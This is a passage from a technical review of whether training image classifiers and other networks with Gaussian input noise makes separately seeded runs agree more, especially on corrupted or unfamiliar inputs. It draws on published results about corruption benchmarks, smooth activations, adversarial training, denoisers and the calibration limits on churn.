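| Snow | 83.3% | 87.3% | +4.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 91.8% | −2.2 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | −9.6 |
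| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | −18.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | −33.3 |

Accuracy rose on seven of the 15 corruptions and fell on the other eight. Three of the seven were other kinds of random noise (shot, speckle and impulse), and these account for the whole gain in average accuracy. On the remaining 12 corruptions, average accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.4 per cent. At the most severe level of contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 86 to 19 per cent, where random guessing would score 10 per cent.

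Ford and colleagues reported one accuracy for each setting and no spread across seeds, so their results don't directly measure how much networks trained from different seeds agree. The results do show that noise did not make networks more reliable on all unfamiliar inputs, because networks trained with it were less accurate on foggy images than networks trained without it.

Their measurements also show that the effect carries over only partly from training images to new ones. Networks trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of equally noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4 and 62.2 per cent. The networks had thus learned the right answer for almost all noisy versions of the training images. The theory that predicts agreement between runs is firmest for noisy training images, but people use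 networks on new images.

### Why fog and contrast are different

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation improved accuracy under corruptions that mainly disturb fine detail but reduced it under fog and changes of contrast. They traced the difference to spatial frequency.

Photographs contain strong coarse patterns, such as a dark object against a light sky, and much weaker fine texture. Independent noise on each pixel is equally strong at every scale, so it obscures the fine texture long before it affects the coarse patterns. A network trained with such noise therefore learns to rely on the coarse patterns. This helps when a corruption disturbs fine detail, as random noise and pixelation do, but fog adds a coarse, cloudy pattern that interferes with the patterns the network relies on.

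Low contrast causes trouble for a related reason. Suppose a bird's wing differs from the sky by 0.3 in brightness. If the contrast drops to a tenth, the difference becomes 0.03. A network trained without noise may still respond to it, but a network trained with noise of σ = 0.1 has learned that differences of this size are usually noise. Training with noise favors large cues, as derived earlier for a linear model, and low contrast makes the useful cue small.

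The explanation fits fog, contrast and the noise corruptions well, but blur is harder to account for. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse patterns, so a network that relies on them should cope with it. Yet in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training with Gaussian noise reduced accuracy under motion blur by almost ten points. Adversarial training, which also smooths the network, reduced it by less than one point.

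### Stronger noise on ImageNet

A year later, Rusak and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet by further training a trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and noisy photographs. With σ = 0.5, average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 49.4 per cent. Accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions alone rose from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent, so the gain here extended beyond random noise. AugMix did better on those corruptions, with 50.4 per cent.

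They attribute this to the choice of σ. Earlier studies had used noise that was either so strong that networks specialised in it or too weak to make much difference. Leaving half of each batch clean may also have helped, because training on clean inputs helps the network keep using fine detail.

Tolerance of Gaussian noise poorly predicted accuracy on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues measured how far they could move an image in a random direction before the network misclassified it. The typical distance was 39 for the original network, 75 after training with σ = 0.5, and 130 after training with a range of weaker noise levels. But the most tolerant network reached only 45.2 per cent accuracy on the corruptions other than noise, compared with 47.1 per cent for the one trained with σ = 0.5.

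The file format of the test images probably affected the comparison too. The public version of ImageNet-C consists of JPEG files, so every corrupted image also has compression artefacts. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network both ways:

| Corruption | File type | No noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Uncompressed | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Fog | JPEG | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | Uncompressed | 45.2% | 39.0% |
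| Contrast | JPEG | 35.9% | 35.8% |

On uncompressed images, training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by about six percentage points under both fog and low contrast. The loss disappeared on the JPEG files, most likely because the noise-trained network better tolerates fine-grained compression artefacts. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, as the benchmark's creators advise, so their results may understate how much Gaussian noise reduces accuracy under these corruptions.

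JPEG compression could also sharply reduce the noise-trained network's accuracy. On images with the strongest Gaussian noise, the network classified 57 per cent correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10 per cent of the corresponding JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. A network can evidently be robust to one kind of noise and still fail when that noise changes slightly.

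Neither study reported how much accuracy varied across training seeds, but their results matter for measuring seed-dependence on corrupted images. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on shot noise rose by more than 30 percentage points. That would lower the ceiling on churn from 81 to 16 per cent, and churn would almost certainly fall. Under low contrast the ceiling would rise from 16 to 82 per cent, and churn could easily increase. Gaussian augmentation would therefore appear to reduce disagreement on a test set made up mostly of noisy images, and might appear to increase it on one made up of foggy images.

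### Penalising inconsistent predictions

Gaussian augmentation asks the network to give the correct label to a noisy image. Another approach asks it to give the noisy image the same prediction as the clean one. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, call their version DiGN. Its loss for a training image x is

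ordinary loss on x + λ · average of D(p(x), p(x + σε)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities, λ sets the strength of the second term, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p, q) = Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c), which is zero when the two lists are identical. For each noisy copy, the method draws σ at random between 0 and a maximum, so that the network doesn't specialise in one noise level.

For small σ, the average divergence is approximately

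(σ²/2) Σ p_c ‖∇log p_c‖².

With two classes this equals ½σ²p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where a is the network's score for the first class. This is the slope penalty Bishop derived for Gaussian augmentation with cross-entropy, without the curvature term. The consistency method therefore applies only the smoothing part of Gaussian noise, and λ controls its strength separately from σ.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis argue that the method also reduces the curvature of the loss. Their proof treats the matrix in this approximation as the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These are equal only if the network's scores are locally linear or its probabilities already match the labels. The slope result does not depend on either condition.

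The DiGN paper reports that, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the method improved accuracy under unfamiliar kinds of noise by 4.2 to 18.4 per cent compared with adversarial training and several strong augmentation methods. Combining DiGN with more varied augmentation improved accuracy across all common corruptions by 3.7 per cent relative to the best earlier methods. The need for more varied augmentation is consistent with the results above, since Gaussian noise alone helps most against other kinds of noise.

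The consistency term compares a network's predictions only with each other. Two separately trained networks could therefore each make the same prediction for a photograph and all its noisy copies, yet disagree with each other about what the photograph shows. Training has to compare two networks to penalise this disagreement directly, as co-distillation does.

### Recognising that an input is unfamiliar

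A system can try to detect an unfamiliar input and request help instead of trying to predict well on it. The usual approach computes a score from a trained network, such as its highest class probability, and rejects inputs whose score is too low.

How well a method detects unfamiliar images depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. The unfamiliar images ranged from classes closely related to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

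Detection improved with accuracy among networks less accurate than the standard one, most of which were adversarially trained, but declined slightly as accuracy rose above the standard network's. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in detection scores, and the particular combination of network and detection method accounted for another 21 per cent. A detector that works well with an ordinary network may therefore work poorly with one trained differently, even if that network is more accurate.

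One of the recipes was NoisyMix, but its result would not isolate the effect of Gaussian noise. Theory suggests that noise has two opposing effects. It lowers a network's confidence near the boundaries between classes, which could make the highest probability a better warning sign. But it also trains the network to treat disturbed images as normal, so a detector may accept a badly corrupted image it would otherwise have rejected. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on the output probabilities worsened most when the network misclassified familiar images. With the highest probability as the score, the AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones was 90.7 per cent when the network classified the familiar images correctly and 67.7 per cent when it did not.

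If noise makes runs agree, it can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Some systems train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick's experiments showed that this works reasonably well for severely corrupted images. But if training with noise leads every network to give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to detect. Krumpl and colleagues used one network per recipe, so their results cannot be used to measure the size of this effect.

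### Simulators that use their own predictions

Some networks produce their own unfamiliar inputs. A learned simulator predicts the next state of a physical system, such as a moving fluid, from the current state. To simulate a longer period, it uses each prediction as the next input. Each prediction is slightly wrong, so the inputs gradually move away from the training data.

A simple case shows why noise helps. Suppose the state has two coordinates, u and v, and v is always zero in the training data. A linear model predicts the next v as a·v plus a multiple of u. Because v is always zero, training never changes a from its random initial value, set by the seed. If that value comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, then |a| is greater than 1 in about one run in three, and in those runs any small error in v grows at every step. With a = 1.5, an error of one millionth reaches 1 after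 about 34 steps, even though the model fits the training data perfectly.

Suppose we now add noise to the inputs but leave the correct next state unchanged. The training inputs then include nonzero values of v, and the model learns that the next v is still zero, so a shrinks towards zero in every run and errors in v die out. The mechanism is the same as in the two-cue example, but the benefit is much larger because a long simulation applies the model repeatedly and can be ruined by a leftover weight that would only shift a single prediction.

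Noise also introduces an error that accumulates. If u grows by 10 per cent per step and has a typical size of 1 in the training data, noise with σ = 0.1 makes the model learn a growth factor of 1.089 instead of 1.1. The simulated value is about 1 per cent too low after one step and 39 per cent too low after 50. Simulators therefore need noise that is large enough to cover their own errors, but not much larger.

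In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues simulated water, sand and soft materials as collections of particles. They trained the network on single steps and added noise to the particles' recent motion, so that the training inputs resembled the imperfect states the simulator would later produce. The trained simulator remained stable over thousands of steps.

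Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022) studied the effect more systematically in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*. They trained reservoir computers to predict the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic motion in space and time. Reservoir computers are recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the output weights and the inner connections keep their random initial values. They compared input noise with several other regularisation methods, and with a new penalty that approximates the average effect of many small noise draws without drawing any.

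Both noise and the penalty gave simulations that appeared to stay stable indefinitely and had statistics very similar to those of the true system. Both also gave substantially more accurate short-term forecasts than the other methods. The penalty's success suggests that the noise helped through its average smoothing effect rather than its randomness.

Stable simulations from different seeds can still disagree. Two reservoirs have different random connections and therefore different best output weights, like the random-feature models described earlier. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between their predictions grows until the two states are unrelated. If the difference doubles in each unit of time, making the runs agree a thousand times more closely at the start delays the divergence by only about ten units. For long simulations, it makes more sense to compare the runs' long-term averages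 and other statistics than their states at a particular moment.

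## Whether smoother networks agree more from run to run

No published study seems to have trained networks from several seeds, with and without Gaussian input noise, and compared their predictions on the same out-of-distribution inputs. The chest X-ray study had a suitable design, but it reported the spread of scores, which grew in the main experiment, and not how often two runs agreed. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from noise-trained networks that differed in more than their seed and from other ways of making networks smoother.

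### How Gaussian noise changed the variance of predictions

The closest measurements are by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise that was redrawn during training, raising σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for ordinary test images varied between networks. The variance rose with σ, peaked near the level at which the networks began to misclassify more than 2 per cent of their noisy training images, and then fell. When they drew the noise only once, the variance kept rising.

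Ford and colleagues used similar networks, which still classified 99.4 per cent of noisy training images correctly at σ = 0.25. The peak is therefore probably above that level, which puts the noise people usually add on the rising side. At face value, this is evidence against the central claim, at least for familiar inputs.

However, Yu and colleagues estimated the variance by splitting the training set in two and training a network on each half, so their figure combines the effects of the data and the seed. Another of their experiments suggests that the data alone could account for the whole pattern. They found the same rise and fall in logistic regression, a linear classifier, when they trained it on inputs with worst-case changes. Its loss is convex, so the starting weights should hardly matter once training has converged, and the variance must come from the training sample.

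Their two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. They drew 20 random points in a square and trained a network to keep its decision boundary out of a small box around each point. Larger boxes made the boundary more jagged, and it bent in different places for different samples. Two networks trained on the same sample would have to keep their boundaries out of the same boxes. Stronger smoothing could therefore make networks trained on different data disagree more, while making networks trained on the same data agree more.

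Yu and colleagues also tested the noise-trained networks on images altered by worst-case attacks. The variance fell as the training noise increased, at every strength of attack. This is the closest result to a direct test on altered inputs, and it supports the claim. But the attack was computed separately for each network, so no two networks were tested on the same altered image.

For ordinary corruptions, such as blur and fog, they measured the variance after adversarial training and AugMix but not after Gaussian noise. Adversarial training with small changes raised the variance on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones. AugMix lowered it steadily as the augmentation became stronger. In both cases the error of the average prediction fell too, so higher accuracy may explain part of the drop in variance. The opposite results on clean and corrupted images are a good reason not to infer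 the effect on one from the effect on the other.

### Noise and seeds inside the network

He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, compared networks by their internal activity instead of their predictions. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 from three seeds, adding Gaussian noise to a square patch of each training image. They recorded how the layer before the output responded to 10,000 clean test images. They treated each network's responses as a cloud of points and measured the distance between two networks as the angle left after shifting, scaling and rotating one cloud to match the other as closely as possible.

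Below a noise level of about 0.2, adding noise changed the responses roughly as much as changing the seed did. This would be expected if any small change to training makes runs diverge, as Summers and Dinneen found. Above that level, adding noise changed the responses more than changing the seed did.

The noise also moved the networks from all three seeds along similar paths, but networks can move in parallel without getting closer together. The published comparison isn't designed to show whether these did, because it averages the distances between seeds over pairs trained with noise and pairs trained without it. It also doesn't cover unfamiliar images.

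### Smooth activation functions

The best evidence that smoothness can make retrained networks more alike comes from activation functions. A ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*, replaced the kink with a curved section of width 2β. Their activation function, SmeLU, is

- 0 for x ≤ −β,
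- (x + β)²/(4β) for x between −β and β,
- x for x ≥ β.

They argue that the jump in slope can lock a unit early in training into a state that depends on the order of the examples, and that the other units then adjust to that state. With a gradual change in slope, the units can keep adjusting, and the loss has fewer separate minima where training can end.

They tested this on Criteo, a public dataset of 45 million online advertisements, by training networks to predict whether a user clicks. They trained 40 networks for each activation function, with different starting weights and data orders. The relative prediction difference is how far a run's predicted probabilities typically lie from the average over runs, as a percentage of that average. Swish is another smooth activation function, and its curve is smoother when β is smaller.

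| Activation function | AUROC, mean ± standard deviation | Relative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.781 ± 0.0144 | 36.3% |
| SmeLU, β = 1 | 0.783 ± 0.0116 | 30.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 2 | 0.786 ± 0.0068 | 25.2% |
| SmeLU, β = 2.5 | 0.787 ± 0.0012 | 22.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 4 | 0.787 ± 0.0012 | 22.8% |
| Swish, β = 4 | 0.760 ± 0.0170 | 39.5% |
| Swish, β = 1 | 0.766 ± 0.0211 | 45.3% |

Compared with ReLU, SmeLU cut the difference between runs by more than a third and slightly improved the AUROC. AUROC varied twelve times as much across the ReLU networks as across the best SmeLU networks, which suggests that some ReLU networks trained badly. Part of SmeLU's advantage may come from avoiding failed runs. Swish is also smooth, but it did worse than ReLU on both measures, and its smoother versions differed more between runs, so smoothness alone was not enough.

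Swish did better on a private set of advertising data with hundreds of billions of examples. Two ReLU networks differed by more than 10 per cent on this data, while most of the smooth functions, including Swish, gave smaller differences and better accuracy. On MNIST, with 12 networks per setting, ReLU was again less consistent than the best smooth functions. None of these experiments used shifted test data.

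SmeLU is exactly the average output of a ReLU unit when uniform noise between −β and β is added to the unit's input. Gaussian noise on the network's input rounds off the average output of a first-layer unit in the same way, as in the analysis by Kolomyaki and colleagues. For β = 2.5, the uniform noise has a standard deviation of 1.44. If a unit's incoming weights have length 1, matching that would take input noise with σ = 1.44, far more than people normally use.

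SmeLU also smooths every layer for every input, however far the input lies from the training data, whereas input noise acts around the training points. And a ReLU network trained with noise still has kinks once the noise is removed. The activation results therefore support the general idea that smoothness helps, but they give little indication of how much a small amount of input noise would achieve.

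Shamir and Lin (2022) write in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* that standard methods such as regularisation, dropout and data augmentation do not solve the problem of predictions differing between runs in Google's production systems, and that those that do reduce the differences also reduce accuracy. They are judging recommendation systems in general, whose inputs are mostly categories, and do not single out Gaussian noise.

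### Why denoisers agree

Diffusion models are the clearest case of networks that train with Gaussian noise and end up alike. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* that separately trained models, even ones with different architectures, often generate nearly the same image when they start from the same random noise and use a sampling method that adds no further randomness.

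Kadkhodaie and colleagues reported a stronger result the same year in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They trained two denoisers on sets of face photographs with no images in common. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training images, but with about 100,000 images each, the two networks generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise.

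The two networks had different training images, so their noise-averaged targets also differed. Instead of matching those targets, the networks must have come close to the best denoiser for faces in general. This also bears on why separately trained models still agree when generation takes them outside the shells of noisy training images, which Song and colleagues' experiments left open.

A classifier trained with a little noise is in a much weaker position, for several reasons.

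A denoiser's output contains more information than a classifier's. For a CIFAR-10 image, a denoiser must produce 3,072 correct numbers, while a classifier only has to choose one of ten labels. A classifier can label a photograph of a bird from either the bird or the trees behind it, so two runs can rely on different cues, but a denoiser has to restore both the bird and the trees.

**Denoisers train with much heavier noise than classifiers.** In the linear two-cue example, noise with σ = 0.1 took about 350 steps to halve the leftover starting weights. With σ = 1 and the same learning rate, it would take about three steps. Heavy noise also fills the gaps between training images. A classifier can't use this much noise without losing accuracy on clean images, but a denoiser needs to work at every noise level.

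Two runs with low excess loss must agree on average over noisy inputs. This guarantee covers much of what a denoiser does, because its test inputs are noisy like its training inputs. It applies less directly to a classifier, which people use on clean images and, in the cases that matter here, on unfamiliar ones.

Two denoisers that differ slightly produce slightly different images, whereas two classifiers whose decision boundaries differ slightly give different labels to inputs that fall between the two boundaries.

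Results from denoisers show that training with Gaussian noise can make deep networks agree closely with each other, even at points the noise does not reach. They do not show the same for classifiers trained with small noise.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, like Gaussian augmentation, makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. To a first approximation, adversarial training penalises the slope of the loss in the worst direction, while Gaussian noise penalises the squared slope in every direction. Adversarial training is usually a much stronger constraint, so if smoothing makes networks more alike, the effect should be easy to see in adversarially trained networks.

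In "If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All" (2022), Jones and colleagues argued that adversarial training makes networks more alike. They found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks had very similar internal representations, even with different architectures.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) also found high agreement, in this case between predictions rather than representations. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. For each of 1,000 photographs, they started from random pixels and adjusted them until the first network's internal response matched its response to the photograph. They then checked whether the second network gave the synthetic image the same label as the first did.

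Ordinary networks agreed on 52 per cent of these images when one network was the reference and 35 per cent when the other was. For adversarially trained networks, the figures were 89 and 90 per cent. This is unusually relevant evidence that smoother networks agree more, because the images are very unlike the training data and the networks had the same architecture.

However, the comparison used different test images for the two kinds of network, because each pair was tested on images made from its own members. Images made from an adversarially trained network usually contain recognisable parts of the original object, while those made from an ordinary network often don't. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from easier images. On ordinary photographs, adversarial training slightly lowered the similarity of the two networks' representations, from 0.967 to 0.937, where 1 is a perfect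 match.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim on ordinary photographs and found the opposite. It compared networks of up to seven architectures, trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, or CIFAR-10, at several strengths of adversarial training. Two networks predicted the same class less often as the adversarial training got stronger. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their full lists of probabilities also showed no sign of the predictions converging. The paired networks had different architectures, so these figures do not measure the effect of the seed alone.

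Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs, which allows them to disagree more often. At the strongest setting, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.8 to 53.1 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 75.8 to 62.8 per cent for ResNet-50. Under the limits on churn given earlier, these two networks could agree on 46 to 94 per cent of images after ordinary training, and on 16 to 90 per cent after adversarial training.

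Klabunde and colleagues point out that the robust networks' lower accuracy did not force the drop in agreement, since they could have agreed much more than they did. But they also report that agreement rose relative to the possible range. Adversarial training may therefore have made the networks' mistakes more alike while adding so many that total agreement fell, which is still worse for someone who needs consistent predictions.

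On ImageNet, the networks' internal representations became more similar with stronger adversarial training, as Jones and colleagues had found. There was no clear trend on the two smaller datasets. Klabunde and colleagues therefore looked for the source of the disagreement in the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. They replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one, trained from scratch for 30 passes through the ordinary training images, and left the rest of each network unchanged.

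The networks with new final layers agreed more often than both the original robust networks and ordinary networks, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell slightly, so higher accuracy cannot explain the increase in agreement.

Their suggested explanation is that a network's early layers settle first, so the final layer gets stable inputs only near the end of training, when it has little time left to converge. Once the earlier layers are fixed, training the final layer is a convex problem, and similar representations should lead to similar solutions. The new layers may also have agreed more because they trained on ordinary images instead of attacked ones. Retraining the final layers of ordinary networks in the same way would help separate the effect of robust representations from the effect of retraining.

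Retraining only the final layer takes little compute, so anyone using Gaussian noise could try it. It may not be enough to make runs agree, since in the chest X-ray study every run had the same frozen features and noise still widened the spread of scores.

### Smoothness itself varies between seeds

The claim that noise reduces seed-dependence assumes that runs trained without it differ in ways that smoothing can remove. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* gives evidence that such runs differ in how stable their predictions are near the data. The study trained ten small residual networks on MNIST without added noise and stopped each when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. A verifier then tried to prove, for 100 test images, that changing the pixels by up to a given amount could not alter the prediction.

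| Largest change per pixel | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

These differences come from the runs themselves rather than the choice of test images. When the researchers split the images into two halves, the networks' performance on one half had a correlation of at least 0.966 with their performance on the other.

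The spread looks less extreme when expressed as the size of change a network can withstand. Between changes of 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 15 per cent, in the change a typical network can withstand. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed to certify some stable predictions.

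A second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, gave smaller standard deviations, between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Gaussian noise acts directly on the slope near training images, so it might well reduce this kind of variation. The study did not test that, and equally stable networks can still disagree about the label.

### Augmentation at equal accuracy

Comparisons of agreement between runs are hard to interpret when accuracy also differs. Jordan avoided this problem in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* by comparing two changes to a standard CIFAR-10 training recipe, each of which lowered average accuracy to 87.5 per cent. One removed all data augmentation (flipping images, shifting them by up to two pixels and blanking out a square). The other kept the augmentation but removed 80 per cent of the training images. The variance in accuracy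 between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the smaller training set.

Predictions for single images probably varied more too. Combining the predictions of many runs raised accuracy to 91.2 per cent without augmentation and to 89.8 per cent with less data. Combining runs helps only where they make different mistakes, so the larger gain suggests more disagreement between runs.

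This is good evidence that augmentation can make runs more alike, and not just by making them more accurate. However, Jordan does not know why it works. The test images were also familiar ones, and the recipe included no Gaussian noise. A flipped or shifted photograph still looks like a photograph, whereas noise changes an image in ways that real photographs seldom vary.

Jordan studied shifted data separately, using 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. For each test set, he estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs if the set were unlimited, which removes the chance effects of a small sample. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.071 for a newly collected set meant to match them, and 0.257 for sketches of the same objects. So runs with almost the same true accuracy on familiar images can differ more on unfamiliar ones.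 He did not repeat the experiment without augmentation, so it doesn't show whether augmentation narrows those differences.

### Why some disagreement is unavoidable

Even a perfect smoothing method could not remove all disagreement on familiar data without a drawback. Jordan builds on class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. If many training runs are calibrated in this way, then the images that, for example, 30 per cent of the runs label "cat" are cats about 30 per cent of the time.

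Suppose that there are two classes and that a share q of the runs chooses the first class for a certain group of images.

1. Two runs picked at random disagree on one of these images with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of the images belongs to the first class. A random run gets these wrong with probability 1 − q.
3. The remaining share, 1 − q, belongs to the second class, and a random run gets these wrong with probability q.
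4. The average error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate of disagreement.

The same result holds for any number of classes, so if runs are calibrated in this sense, churn equals the average error rate. A recipe with an error rate of 10 per cent would then have a churn of 10 per cent.

Jordan derives how much accuracy must vary between runs on two-class tasks. The variance on a test set of n images is about the error rate divided by 2n, provided the runs are equally good overall. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.22 percentage points. He checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996).

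The rule for churn fits some of the earlier measurements well. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks, churn was within one percentage point of the error rate both with and without weight decay. The rule did not hold with co-distillation, which directly penalises disagreement; churn was then almost six points below the error rate. It also did not hold in Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet networks, where churn was well below the error rate.

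Disagreement between runs is unavoidable only if the training recipe stays calibrated. Jordan also trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs was below 0.01 percentage points. Such runs make almost the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong. Agreement would be equally unhelpful if Gaussian noise reduced disagreement well below the error rate.

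Calibration often fails on unfamiliar inputs. Runs that all learned the same shortcut can make the same wrong prediction on every input, which gives a churn of zero and an error rate of 100 per cent. When calibration fails, the calibration argument sets no lower limit on churn, and noise could greatly reduce disagreement without making any prediction more accurate.
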